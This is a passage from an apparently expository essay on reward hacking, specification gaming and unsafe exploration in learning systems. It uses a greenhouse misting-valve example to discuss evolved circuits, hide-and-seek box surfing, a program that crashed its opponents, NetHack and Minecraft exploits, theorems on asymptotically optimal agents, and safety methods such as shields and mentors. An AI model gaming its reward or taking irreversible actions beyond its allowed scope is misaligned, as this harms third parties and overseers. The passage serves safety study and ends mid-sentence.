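A third case, closer to AlphaGo and its threats, comes from a five-in-a-row tournament on an unlimited board, in which students at the University of Texas at Austin entered programs. One program, developed by an evolutionary algorithm, often won by opening with a move extremely far away. Its opponents enlarged their stored boards to include the move, ran out of memory and crashed. The program didn't need a model of computer memory, because the algorithm had selected it for winning. AlphaGo's search, by contrast, would not rate a move higher for an effect that its model left out.

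Disabling an actuator may not remove the ability it provided. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers prevented a robot arm's gripper from opening or closing. An evolutionary algorithm still found a way to grip a box firmly, by striking it so that the impact forced the fingers open.

Different kinds of algorithms can find such exploits. In the early 1990s, an evolutionary algorithm meant to produce walking creatures instead produced tall ones that gained speed by falling over. Dharna and colleagues note that reinforcement learning later found closely related tricks.

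### A circuit that became a radio

*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes a search run in real hardware. Its goal was a 25,000-cycle-per-second oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular electrical wave. Engineers normally set the timing with a capacitor, but this search had only ten transistors and a board of programmable switches to connect them.

An evolutionary algorithm chose the switch settings. A computer loaded each design onto the board, waited five milliseconds, and measured the output 20 times over the next two milliseconds. For frequencies above 60 cycles per second, the score was

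score = a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|),

where a is the average strength of the output, f is its average frequency, and f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest frequencies measured. The constant k makes the second term worth 3 for a perfectly steady wave at the target frequency. A steady wave at 20,000 cycles per second would get 2.4 for that term. An output that averaged 25,000 but varied between 20,000 and 30,000 would get 2.

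Ten of the 20 runs produced working oscillators. Some other circuits scored well even though their output was weak and its frequency fluctuated rapidly. They were amplifying radio signals from nearby computers, picked up by metal tracks on the board that served as an aerial. Over two milliseconds, the signals were steady enough to earn a good score.

Other circuits also depended on their surroundings. Some worked only while connected to the oscilloscope used to measure them. Some of the successful oscillators stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench.

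Lehman and colleagues recount an earlier experiment in which Adrian Thompson evolved a chip to tell two frequencies apart. Thompson disabled the parts that were not connected to the chip's main circuit, expecting no change, and the chip performed worse. Those parts had apparently been influencing the circuit electromagnetically.

Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation could not have produced the radio, because its programmers must decide in advance which physical effects to include. This is a good reason to expect more surprises from real hardware, but simulations can also surprise their programmers. OpenAI's researchers, for example, didn't realize that the rules they chose made box surfing possible.

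### Selection without a model

The radio is the hardest case for the claim that narrow knowledge protects people from an optimizer, because the algorithm that built it had no world model to narrow. It made no predictions and had no representation of radio waves, aerials or computers. It needed only a way to vary the circuits and a score for each one.

A similar search could exploit the misting valve. Suppose the greenhouse owner tries several versions of the controller and keeps the one that holds the temperature in range most often. One version happens to open the valve on hot afternoons. Under the earlier probabilities, it would succeed on about 19 of 20 such afternoons, compared with 12 for a version that leaves the valve shut, so the owner would almost certainly keep it. Neither the controller nor the selection procedure would need information about evaporation or detect the neighbours'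 loss.

The radio is limited evidence about actuators, because the search found a new source of input rather than a new way to affect the world. The hide-and-seek agents and the tic-tac-toe player are more direct evidence about outputs.

As with social media feeds, selection can favour an effect only after it has occurred. If nobody had left a computer running near the board, the algorithm could not have selected a circuit that received its signals. Similarly, selection cannot favour a frozen controller's use of a new valve until someone resumes training or starts choosing between versions by their results.

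### Agents that start from pretrained knowledge

Teams training language-model agents by reinforcement learning in 2025 and 2026 reported that the agents sometimes used their tools in ways nobody had requested. These agents began with broad knowledge, so several reasons for discounting the older experiments apply less to them.

The number of trials is the clearest example. Learning hide-and-seek from scratch took hundreds of millions of games. In *Agent Lightning v1.0*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) raised a language model's success on a programming benchmark from 41.8% to 56.4% with only 6,000 training examples. The model could already program, so it only had to improve a skill, which is easier than discovering one. The agent in *Let It Flow* (2025) trained on far more data, over a million recorded attempts at tasks, but this is still a small fraction of the 380 million hide-and-seek games.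 Some language models have also worked out what disguised tools do, within a single episode and with no further training.

Easy resets still matter, and software agents still have them during training. The system behind *Let It Flow* can run tens of thousands of isolated computer environments at once, and if an agent damages one, the others keep running. Real hardware can also be easy to reset. In the radio experiment, loading and testing a circuit could take as little as eight milliseconds. Greenhouse experiments are harder to repeat, because there is at most one hot afternoon a day and restarting the controller doesn't refill the tank. Pretrained knowledge can reduce the number of experiments an agent needs, but it can't undo their effects.

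A search from scratch also needs a score that rewards partial progress. Before the radio appeared, Layzell had tried rewarding only oscillation, but random circuits almost never oscillated. To get the search started, he had to reward any output, including noise, which later allowed the radio circuits to score well. Pretrained agents depend much less on rewards for partial progress. For example, He and Zhang's programming agent learned from rewards based only on the final outcome. A model can learn from such rewards only if it already succeeds at some tasks.

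The objection about simulator flaws is partly right. A real box wouldn't carry a seeker across the floor, and a policy that relied on surfing would fail outside the game. However, the radio came from a real laboratory, where the search exploited ordinary physics that nobody had considered. Software agents also act in environments that contain programming errors, so a bug can be part of the world they will work in.

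Pretrained knowledge can even help an agent find new exploits. Dharna and colleagues describe an experiment with NetHack, a dungeon game, in which researchers based part of the reward on what a language model rated as progress. The task was to find a character called the Oracle several levels down. The agent succeeded 40% of the time without leaving the first level. It ate a monster that causes hallucinations, and when another monster briefly looked like the Oracle, the software counted the task as complete. Earlier algorithms had not found this loophole, and the researchers suspected that the language model's guidance had led the agent to explore more deeply.

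Knowledge can also lead an agent away from an exploit. OpenAI trained an agent on videos of people playing Minecraft, then used reinforcement learning to teach it to make tools. The agent learned a trick that made an item appear in its inventory without being properly crafted. The item earned a reward but was useless for making anything else. A version trained only on the opening minutes of human games, when players make basic tools, did not learn the trick. The researchers thought this version had a better grasp of proper crafting, which made larger rewards possible later. The greenhouse controller has no such reason to avoid using the valve, because misting earns a reward the same afternoon and the neighbours' loss never lowers its score.

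## Why guaranteed optimal learning requires dangerous exploration

The hide-and-seek agents discovered box surfing because their training happened to include enough experimenting. Some theoretical agents are guaranteed to eventually do as well as possible in any environment a computer could simulate. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proved that such an agent has to keep testing everything it can do. In a dangerous world, these tests either destroy the agent or continue until it can no longer destroy itself.

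### Optimal in the limit

The guarantee is called asymptotic optimality, and *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) defines a strong and a weak form. Both compare the reward an agent can expect from now on, V, with what the best possible policy could expect from the same position, V*. Later rewards count less, and the values are scaled so that 1 means the maximum reward at every step. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if the gap V* − V shrinks to zero with probability 1, and weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of the gap over all steps so far shrinks to zero.

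Suppose one vent setting keeps the greenhouse in range two thirds of the time and another only one third. A strongly optimal controller's chance of picking the worse setting must fall to zero. A weakly optimal controller could still pick it for an hour at step 1,000, step 10,000, step 100,000 and so on, because those hours make up a shrinking share of its running time.

The guarantee must hold in every environment in some class. Cohen and colleagues use the class of all environments whose probabilities a computer program could calculate. That class includes environments with hidden states, changing rules, and traps, which are states from which an agent can never recover its earlier prospects.

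Falling into a trap doesn't violate the guarantee, because V* is measured from the agent's current situation. If no policy can earn reward inside the trap, V and V* are both zero. An agent that destroys itself on its first step therefore counts as asymptotically optimal. For this reason, *AIXIjs* (2017), which presents software for comparing such agents, recommends treating the criterion with some skepticism.

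### The Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner

Lattimore and Hutter proved that no policy without random choices can have the strong guarantee. Suppose "up" gives a reward of 0.5 and "down" gives none. A strongly optimal agent must eventually stop making long runs of "down". But in another possible environment, every "down" after a long enough run of them gives a reward of 1, and an agent that has stopped making long runs for good will never find this out. An agent that makes random choices can avoid the problem by exploring less and less without ever stopping. If it explores with probability 1/t at step t, it explores about 14 times in its first million steps.

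*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) presented the Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, or Inq, the first agent known to have the strong guarantee in all computable environments, including random ones. Inq starts with a probability for every computable environment, higher for simpler ones, and updates these probabilities as it observes. It eventually chooses most of its actions to maximize expected reward. The rest belong to "expeditions", plans of one or more steps that Inq chooses because it expects to learn the most from them.

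At each step, the probability of taking the next action of a particular m-step expedition is the smaller of

1/(m²(m + 1)) and η × (expected information gain),

where η is a constant and the information gain measures how much the expedition should change Inq's probabilities. For a three-step expedition the first term is 1/36. Inq decides afresh at every step whether to continue, so its chance of choosing the same expedition three times running is at most 1 in 46,656.

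Inq's starting probabilities leave it only a finite amount to learn. Its rate of exploration therefore falls to zero, but only as its predictions for every course of action become accurate. The proof assumes that Inq does not become more and more farsighted over time. No computer could run Inq exactly, because no computable policy can have this guarantee in all computable environments.

### Destroyed, incapacitated and "No Heaven"

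The theorem about strongly optimal agents applies to any event that could appear in a complete record of the agent's actions, observations and rewards. Under one assumption, the probability is 1 that the event will either happen or become inaccessible.

"Destroyed" means that the event is the agent's own destruction, which Cohen and colleagues deliberately leave undefined. It could mean that every later reward is zero, that the agent's actions no longer affect what it observes, or that a particular person would recognize the agent as destroyed after reading the record.

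"Incapacitated" means that destruction has become inaccessible. An event remains accessible if some computable plan, started from a recognizable situation that keeps recurring, would cause it within a fixed number of steps with at least a fixed probability ε. Cohen and colleagues accept that a chess program isn't incapacitated just because it can't destroy itself. A person or an autopilot, however, would have to lose many other abilities to lose every means of self-destruction. Staff at psychiatric hospitals, for example, know that even a pen gives a patient this capacity.

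The theorem for weakly optimal agents is slightly weaker because it covers only opportunities that recur regularly, meaning in a share of all steps that doesn't shrink to zero.

Both theorems rest on what the paper calls the No Heaven Assumption, that in the true environment no sequence of actions has a value approaching 1. Formally,

lim sup V(h) ≠ 1 with probability 1, as t → ∞,

where h is the history before step t and V is the policy's value in the true environment. The agent may receive the maximum reward infinitely often, but its prospects must not come arbitrarily close to perfect. A greenhouse meets this condition if there is always at least some fixed chance that the temperature will soon leave the range. Cohen and colleagues add that every asymptotically optimal agent known at the time would meet the same fate even without the assumption.

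### Why the agent must try everything

The proof can be followed with a single plan, which is to open the misting valve for an hour when the house is at 33 °C:

1. Suppose the agent stops carrying out this plan after some number of tries, although the house keeps reaching 33 °C.
2. Imagine a second world that is identical to the real one until the agent completes the plan once more. From then on, every reward is the maximum. A computer that could simulate the real world could also simulate this one, so the guarantee covers it.
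3. An agent that never completes the plan again has the same experiences in both worlds, so it behaves the same way in both.
4. In the second world, finishing the plan is worth 1, while the agent's own prospects stay below 1 because of the No Heaven Assumption. The gap never closes, which contradicts the guarantee.

The agent must therefore carry out the plan infinitely often. This holds for plans of any fixed length, which the proof builds up one step at a time, and for any recognizable situation that keeps recurring.

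If a plan destroys the agent with probability at least ε each time the agent tries it, the agent's chance of surviving N separate tries is at most (1 − ε)^N. With ε at 0.1%, this upper bound is about 37% after 1,000 tries and about 0.005% after 10,000.

One of the researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing something wonderful. An asymptotically optimal agent would have to find out. Leike and Hutter (2015) point out in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that BayesExp, a weakly optimal agent, has to take exploratory actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. Better predictions of harm would not stop it from taking these actions.

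Cohen and colleagues also ran approximations of three such agents on a 10-by-10 grid where each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap that gave a reward of −30 at every later step. The agents were Inq, BayesExp and one using Thompson sampling, which picks an environment at random according to its beliefs and acts for a while as if that environment were real. All three explored until they fell into traps. An agent that left its exploring to a mentor who knew where the traps were did better than all of them.

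### A new valve

Neither theorem mentions adding an actuator, but together they imply that a learner can't leave a new one untested if its guarantee still holds for the enlarged action set. If the greenhouse owner gives such a learner the valve, it will open the valve at every temperature that keeps recurring, for every fixed length of time, and so will eventually learn what mist does.

These tests include keeping the valve open for as long as it takes to empty a full tank. Every test uses real water, unlike exploration in the unawareness model. The controller can drain the tank this way without a water gauge, a model of the tank or anything to gain from draining it. The neighbours would be protected only if the tank was already empty or the valve no longer worked when the long test came.

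The guarantee does not penalize a controller for permanently emptying the tank. Suppose, as before, that the best policy without mist keeps the house in range on a hot afternoon with probability 0.6. Once the tank is empty, a controller that achieves 0.6 counts as optimal.

The argument doesn't apply if the valve is missing from the learner's list of actions. The guarantee also covers only what affects the learner's reward, so it never requires the learner to find out about the neighbours' loss.

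### Agents that stop exploring

AIXI, a theoretical agent proposed by Marcus Hutter, also considers every computable environment, but it takes the action with the highest expected reward. It explores when it expects the information to bring more reward than it loses by exploring. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes that AIXI stops exploring once it is sufficiently certain about its environment, so it isn't asymptotically optimal.

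Cohen and colleagues give a small example of a similar agent. A safe action always gives a reward of 0.5. A second action gives 0 before some unknown step and 1 from that step on. The agent starts with a 50% belief that the second action will never give a reward and a 25% belief that it does so from the start. With rewards discounted by a factor of 0.9 per step, trying the second action once at the start is worth 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.45 = 0.5875, which is more than 0.5. If a try at step 100 fails, the agent becomes 99% sure that the action will never give a reward. Another try is then worth at most 0.46, so the agent never tries again.

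An agent like this could leave the valve alone forever after one disappointing test, or never test it, depending on its prior (the probabilities it starts with).

Leike and Hutter constructed an extreme case, the dogmatic prior. They take any computable policy, such as "never open the valve", and define an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but gives no reward forever after the agent first departs from it. The dogmatic prior assigns this environment a weight of 1/(1 + ε), where ε is now a small number that the designer chooses, and divides the rest among all computable environments.

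While the agent obeys, the punishing environment makes the same predictions as the ordinary mixture, so no evidence can lower the punishing environment's weight. With ε at 0.1, the agent remains 91% sure that opening the valve means zero reward forever. Its expected reward from opening the valve is at most 0.09, so it obeys as long as it expects a reward of more than 0.1 from obeying.

### Safety or luck

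A controller with this prior would leave the neighbours' water alone on an ordinary hot afternoon because it has a false belief about the valve. Since it never opens the valve, it can never correct that belief. This protection may fail in a heatwave so severe that the controller expects almost no reward from obeying, because it would then lose little reward by opening the valve.

The same construction works for any policy, including "never close the valve". A controller with that prior would mist continuously because it would expect a bad outcome if it stopped. The Bayesian reasoning is the same in both cases, so it can't be the source of the safety. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) makes the same point about AIXI, whose prior may steer it away from traps or into them.

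A designer could choose the cautious prior deliberately rather than rely on luck, but one who knows enough to write "never open the valve" into the prior could more easily leave the valve off the list of actions. A more useful prior would make the agent cautious about dangers nobody had listed. Ebtekar and Cohen propose one under which the agent believes a reward of −L is possible, although its real rewards lie between 0 and 1. If L is 199, a 1% chance of receiving −L forever lowers the agent's expected value to −1 or below, at which point a mentor takes over. The agent becomes wary of new situations in general, so it also misses some harmless opportunities.

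Designers can also remove a dogma by making the agent explore more. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recommends Thompson sampling to increase exploration, but that makes the agent weakly asymptotically optimal and brings back the danger. In an online discussion, *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, a reader asked Cohen why his paper didn't recommend Bayesian agents instead. Cohen replied that almost any policy is optimal for some prior. A Bayesian agent balances learning against safety, but nothing ensures that the balance is right.

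### Real systems, recovery and time

No computable policy can have the guarantee, so no practical system has it. Practical systems also don't have to treat every computable environment as a real possibility. In the same discussion, another reader pointed out that people know the laws of physics won't change tomorrow, so they can do well without exhaustive testing. Cohen agreed that people can be fairly sure of this, but argued that more realistic kinds of uncertainty still force a choice between giving up knowledge and risking destruction. In the valve example, a reliable manual could make a test unnecessary.

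A system without the full guarantee can face the same danger. Many ordinary learning programs take random actions at a fixed rate. In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Kim and Lee (2026) analyse a theoretical agent that does this and predicts only its own future reward, with no explicit model of its environment. They prove that it eventually comes within any chosen margin of the best possible value. For a margin of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the proof calls for a random action at most once in 1,000 steps. Half of the eight combinations open the valve, so at that rate a controller acting every ten minutes would open it by chance about once every two weeks. The rate never falls, so a tank with enough for fifty openings would be empty within two years if nobody refilled it, even if the controller never learned to use mist.

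A stronger objection is that many environments permit recovery. Much of reinforcement learning theory assumes that an agent can reach every state from every other, so no mistake is permanent. Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), shows that where recovery is possible, and under a condition on how the agent discounts future rewards, the average reward an asymptotically optimal agent loses by not following the best policy from the start shrinks to zero. A greenhouse that overheats at noon has cooled by midnight, and rain may refill the tank. But recovery in this sense concerns only the agent's own future rewards. The controller can recover when the rain comes even if the neighbours' crops have already died.

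The theorem's guarantee also concerns only the limit, so an agent could ignore the valve for ten years, then start exploring, and still be asymptotically optimal. With eight combinations and six steps an hour, there are 262,144 hour-long plans, and trying them one after another would take about 30 years. A controller installed for one summer might never reach the harmful ones. But Inq explores most when it has most to learn, so it could well open a newly installed valve on the first day.

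## Methods for limiting harm while an agent explores

An agent guaranteed to learn the best behaviour in every computable world has to try the misting valve in every way it can, so designers who want a safer agent have to accept a weaker guarantee. The safer methods replace some of the agent's trial and error with knowledge from other sources, such as a cost function, a model of the equipment or a person the agent can ask.

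### Capping an expected cost

A designer could simply subtract a penalty for harm from the reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* argues that this isn't enough, because a violation can be rare but catastrophic, and even one during training may be unacceptable. Constrained reinforcement learning therefore keeps safety separate from reward. The designers write a cost function and set a budget d, and the agent looks for a policy that

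maximizes E[Σ γᵗ rₜ] while keeping E[Σ γᵗ cₜ] ≤ d,

where rₜ and cₜ are the reward and cost at step t, E is the expected value and γ discounts later steps.

The cap applies to average harm, so a 1% chance of 100 units of harm counts the same as a certain 1 unit. Many algorithms for this problem also give no guarantee about harm during learning. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm called SOOPER that is designed to meet the cap in every practice episode.

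SOOPER starts with a cautious policy that is already safe and a budget for a quantity that must be limited, such as water use. Before each action, it adds the amount so far to a pessimistic estimate of how much the action would add if the cautious policy took over afterwards. If the total reaches the budget, the cautious policy takes over at once. Suppose the budget is 1,000 gallons a day, the greenhouse has used 700, and opening the valve again could add 350. The cautious policy takes over, because the total would be 1,050. If later data lower the estimate to 250, the controller may open the valve.

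The researchers tested SOOPER five times, with different random seeds, on a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres without hitting them. By the end of training, the car earned about twice as much reward as the cautious policy, and it met the constraint throughout.

The proof assumes that the cautious policy is safe in every world the designers initially consider plausible, and that they know limits on how abruptly the effects of actions can change. It also assumes that someone resets the system after each episode, which is much easier with a car than with a water tank.

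The cost function matters even more. Suppose the owner assigns a cost of 1 to each hot afternoon when the temperature leaves the range, and caps the expected cost at 0.1 per afternoon. Under the earlier probabilities, the best policy without mist has an expected cost of 0.4, and mist reduces it to 0.05. The controller can meet the cap only by misting, so the safety constraint makes it drain the tank. To prevent this, someone has to know that the tank matters and include water use in the cost.

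### Expanding from a safe setting

SafeOpt, an algorithm for tuning a system by experiment, starts from at least one setting that its users know to be safe and gradually tries settings further away. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) describes an early use on small four-rotor aircraft. A setting counted as safe if its performance stayed above a threshold. After each trial, the algorithm updated which settings it classified as safe. Among those that might be the best or might reveal more safe settings, it then tried the one whose performance was most uncertain.

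The algorithm relies on a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives each setting x a predicted performance m(x) and an uncertainty s(x). *Efficient sample selection for safe learning* (2022) explains how upper and lower bounds from this model determine the safe set. In a version with an explicit smoothness limit, a new setting x is safe if some setting x' that is already safe satisfies

m(x') − k · s(x') − L · |x − x'| ≥ threshold.

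Here k sets the level of caution, and L is the most that performance can change per unit change in the setting. If these assumptions are correct, every trial is very likely to stay above the threshold.

Suppose the greenhouse is at 24 °C and must not fall below 18 °C. The setting is the number of minutes the valve stays open, and the margin k · s is 0.5 °C after a trial. The owner knows that misting can't cool the greenhouse by more than 1 °C a minute. With the valve shut, the lower bound on the temperature is 23.5 °C, 5.5 °C above the threshold. Any opening of up to 5.5 minutes is therefore safe.

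Suppose misting actually cools the house by 0.5 °C a minute. A trial of 5.5 minutes brings the house to 21.25 °C, with a lower bound of 20.75 °C, so the controller can extend the limit by 2.75 minutes to 8.25. The next limits are about 9.6 and 10.3 minutes, and they approach 11 without passing it, while the real limit is 12. But if the owner had wrongly set L to 0.25, the first trial could have lasted 22 minutes and cooled the house to 13 °C.

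SafeOpt can start exploring a new valve because keeping the valve closed is safe and opening it briefly is only a small change from that. Many new actions have no small version to try first. For example, a command to delete a file has no partial version that would show the effect of deleting the whole file.

SafeOpt is also meant for problems in which decisions don't change the system's state, according to *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2018), but each misting trial leaves less water in the tank for the next. In a 10,000-square-foot house, the trials of 5.5, 8.25, 9.6 and 10.3 minutes would use a total of 67 to 135 gallons, and all four would count as safe even if the last one emptied the tank.

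Newer methods handle changing states. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) describes a ground robot that starts in a safe region and has to reach a goal without exceeding a danger score of 4. The researchers decided beforehand what the score measured. In tests across eight environments, the robot consistently reached the goal without exceeding the limit, while the comparison method often failed.

### Shields

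A shield is software that sits between a policy and its actuators. It uses a formal model to check each proposed action, and blocks or changes any that could lead to a violation of a safety rule. The safety guarantee depends on the model and the rule, so it holds even for a badly trained policy.

*Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* (2026) describes a shield that checks a robot's commands against limits on joint positions, speeds, torques and collisions. At each step, it solves a small optimization problem to find the command closest to the policy's choice that respects these limits. On a real humanoid robot, a policy already trained with safety in mind broke the limits 10.04 times a second without the shield and 0.80 times a second with it. On a seven-joint arm, the shield eliminated violations.

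The shield uses control barrier functions, which measure how far a system is from danger and limit how quickly that distance can shrink. A simple version for the tank might keep 1,000 of its 5,000 gallons in reserve and let each hour's misting use at most 10% of the water above the reserve. That allows 400 gallons in the first hour. Misting at the highest rate uses 240 gallons an hour, so the rule would first restrict it in the eighth hour. After that, the permitted amount would keep shrinking, and misting would never use the reserve.

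This shield would protect the neighbours however strongly the controller's objective favoured cooling the house. But it needs a water gauge, an estimate of how much water each opening uses and someone who thought to set a reserve. A shield with the joint and torque limits from the humanoid experiment would let a robot turn the valve's handle, because that movement doesn't endanger the robot.

Other recent work on robots relies on similar prior knowledge. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that existing shields filter actions using predefined constraints, and replaces them with simple geometric rules. *SafeExplorer* (2026) uses a recovery controller to reduce a robot's falls during training. People still have to design its safe region by hand, the controller can fail, and it was tested only in simulation.

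Developers have begun to build shields for language-model agents. Kovalenko and Redchych describe Progent, which gives each tool call only the permissions it needs, and POLAR, which blocks calls whose effects are hard to reverse. Such shields need information about what each call does. In a census of 98,291 registered tools that Kovalenko and Redchych cite, labels describing the tools' effects were common but too coarse to show what a particular call would do. For example, the label "changes the environment" would be true of both the vent and the misting valve.

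A system can sometimes learn which effects are irreversible by watching the order of events. If readings of a full tank always come before readings of an empty one, emptying the tank probably can't be undone. This could give a shield a rule that nobody wrote, but only if the system has a gauge and has records of the tank running dry.

### Planning for the worst plausible world

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe a theoretical agent meant to avoid disasters its designers had never thought of. The agent assigns a probability to every world model in a large class. It selects the most probable models until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β, then chooses the plan whose worst case across those models is best.

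Suppose the greenhouse controller has three models of the valve, with probabilities of 90%, 8% and 2%. Opening the valve is worth 0.95 in the first, 0.2 in the second and 0 in the third, while leaving it shut is worth 0.6 in all three. An agent that maximizes expected reward opens the valve, because doing so is worth about 0.87 on average. A pessimistic agent with β at 0.95 considers the first two models and leaves the valve shut, because opening it could be worth only 0.2. With β at 0.85, it considers only the first model and opens the valve.

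The main theorem is about events that have never happened before. For any such event E, the agent's class of models includes one that matches the real world until E happens and then gives no reward forever. As with the punishing environment in the dogmatic prior, no evidence can single this model out as false until E happens. If β is high enough, the agent keeps considering the model and won't cause E. The probability that it never causes E for the first time is at least

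1 − (1 − β)/w,

where w is the probability that the agent initially gave to the model in which E ends all reward. If w is 0.001, a β of 0.99999 gives a guarantee of 99%. A β of 0.99 gives a negative number, which guarantees nothing.

Pessimism has an advantage over a cost function or a shield because the designers don't have to describe E or know that it is bad. Opening the valve for the first time would be unprecedented, so a sufficiently pessimistic controller would probably leave it shut even if nobody had thought about the neighbours.

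Such an agent would explore very little, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, which may be a person or a policy that is already safe. The agent hands over control when it judges that the mentor might earn much more than the agent's own plan would in the worst case, or when every plan would earn nothing in the worst case. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and hands over control less and less. It can also do better than the mentor. For example, if the mentor flips a coin to choose between rewards of 1 and 0.5, the agent learns to favour the larger reward.

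The theorem makes an exception for events that the mentor causes. If the owner opens the valve once, opening it is no longer unprecedented. Keeping it open for a total of 21 hours, roughly the time needed to empty the tank at the higher rate, would still be unprecedented. But a model that penalizes exactly that total has many equally plausible alternatives, so it would probably start with a very small w. An agent pessimistic enough to take that model into account would also refuse to do many harmless things.

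The proof assumes that the true world is in the agent's class of models. If the class is broad enough to make this likely, nobody can run the algorithm. Cohen and Hutter also mention a 2003 experiment in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Michael Cohen said in the online discussion *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, "exploration isn't safe. Don't do it." He recommended that a person or another trusted entity explore on the agent's behalf.

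Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee to limit harm while it explores. Like Inq, it explores when it expects to learn a lot, but it lets a mentor choose the actions, whereas Inq chooses its own. Mentee learns from the results how the world works and how the mentor behaves. The rest of the time, it takes the actions with the highest expected reward.

The probability that Mentee defers to the mentor falls to zero, as Inq's rate of exploration does. Mentee eventually performs at least as well as the mentor. In the grid world with traps, the mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee deferred on about 6.7% of its steps and collected more reward than the mentor.

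Mentee explores safely, but Cohen and colleagues point out that it could still destroy itself while pursuing reward if it generalized badly from what it had learned. Suppose the greenhouse owner never touches the valve. Mentee would learn how the owner behaves, and would soon have little left to learn by deferring. If it then happened to predict that mist would earn more reward than the vent, it would open the valve itself. The pessimistic agent would be much less likely to do this.

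A mentor could instead watch the agent and veto dangerous actions. Cohen and colleagues consider this better when the mentor can recognize danger, because it interferes less. But they suspect that people often avoid a dangerous sequence of actions only because it is complicated and unfamiliar. An owner might never think of misting all night with the vents shut, yet see nothing wrong with it if the controller proposed it.

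### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

Mentee has to keep track of every possible world. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies a simpler rule, under which the agent asks its mentor for help when the current situation is unlike any the mentor has already dealt with.

The agent is measured by its chance of never causing a catastrophe. This is the product of its chances of avoiding one at each step, so even small risks add up.

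The agent needs some way to apply advice to new situations. Plaut and colleagues assume that if the mentor's action is right in one situation, using it in another adds a risk of at most L times the distance between the two. They prove that even with this assumption, asking rarely is not enough to avoid catastrophe in general. Suppose situations are points on a line from 0 to 1, divided into 10,000 sections, and advice about one section says nothing about the others. With L equal to 1, each wrong action adds an average risk of 0.0025%. An agent that takes a million steps but asks only 1,000 questions has to guess in at least 9,000 sections. If half its guesses are wrong, its chance of avoiding catastrophe is less than 1 in 70,000, while the mentor would certainly have avoided it.

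The problem becomes manageable if the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern simple enough to learn. The agent uses a standard learning algorithm to predict what the mentor would do. Before taking the predicted action, it finds the most similar past situation in which the mentor chose that action. If that situation differs too much from the current one, the agent asks the mentor. It also asks at random now and then to improve its predictions. As the number of steps grows, the agent becomes almost as safe as the mentor, and the share of steps on which it asks approaches zero.

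This result covers only avoiding catastrophe. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extended it to agents that also have to earn reward. In their example of the difficulty, one action leads to high reward forever and another to low reward forever, and an agent without help can't tell which is which. They compare the agent with a mentor who starts in the same place, so an agent that falls into a trap can't count as successful, although it could under asymptotic optimality.

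The guarantee is weak when situations have many features. The number of questions the agent asks grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of features. Ignoring constants, an agent that takes a million steps would ask on about 3% of them with one feature and 53% with ten. The agent also has to measure similarity perfectly, and the researchers acknowledge that detecting unfamiliar situations is a major unsolved problem.

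The familiarity check works well for a new actuator. If the mentor has never opened the valve, there is no similar situation on record, so a controller extended to include the valve would ask before opening it. A hidden tank is much harder to handle, because the theory assumes that the agent observes the whole state, and a controller with only a thermometer does not. Once the owner has approved misting at 33 °C with a full tank, the controller has no reason to ask on a 33 °C afternoon when the tank is nearly empty, because the distance it measures between the two situations is zero.

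### When nobody knows about the tank

The table lists what someone must supply for each method to protect the neighbours, and what can happen if nobody knows that the tank matters.

| Method | What somebody must supply | If nobody knows that the tank matters |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained reinforcement learning (SOOPER) | A cost for using water, a budget and a safe starting policy | The controller meets its temperature cap by misting |
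| SafeOpt | A way to measure the harm, a safe setting and a limit on how fast effects change | Every trial that keeps the house warm enough counts as safe |
| Shield | A rule about water and a model of how the valve affects it | The shield lets the valve open |
| Pessimistic agent | A class of models that includes the true world, a high enough β and a safe mentor | The valve probably stays shut until the owner opens it |
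| Mentee | A mentor who can explore the valve safely | The controller learns about the valve from whatever the owner does with it |
| Asking when unfamiliar | A mentor who knows the danger and a description of the state that includes the water level | The controller asks first, then copies the owner |

If the controller asks its owner what to do, preventing harm depends on the owner's understanding of the valve. An owner who wrongly believes that the valve draws on the public supply will open it every hot afternoon until the tank is empty. The guarantees for Mentee and for the agents that ask would still hold, because they compare the agent only with its mentor, and an agent that copies this owner does exactly as well as the owner.

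Unlike a thermometer, the owner could learn more by following the pipe to the tank before answering, or from neighbours' complaints. But a late correction might take a long time to change what the controller does. Plaut and colleagues assume that the mentor's policy never changes, and the algorithm they write out gives old and new answers equal weight. If random checks had confirmed thirty times that the owner opens the valve at 33 °C, the controller would need about thirty contrary answers before it became more likely to leave the valve shut than to open it.

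## Whether learning during deployment widens a specialized system's knowledge

A greenhouse controller with frozen weights and no memory will learn nothing about the misting valve, even after ten summers of use. Many systems, however, keep learning after deployment, which researchers call continual learning. If the neighbours' water is safe only because the controller's knowledge is narrow, continual learning could remove that protection without anyone deciding to remove it.

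### Four channels and four conditions

A deployed system can change through four channels:

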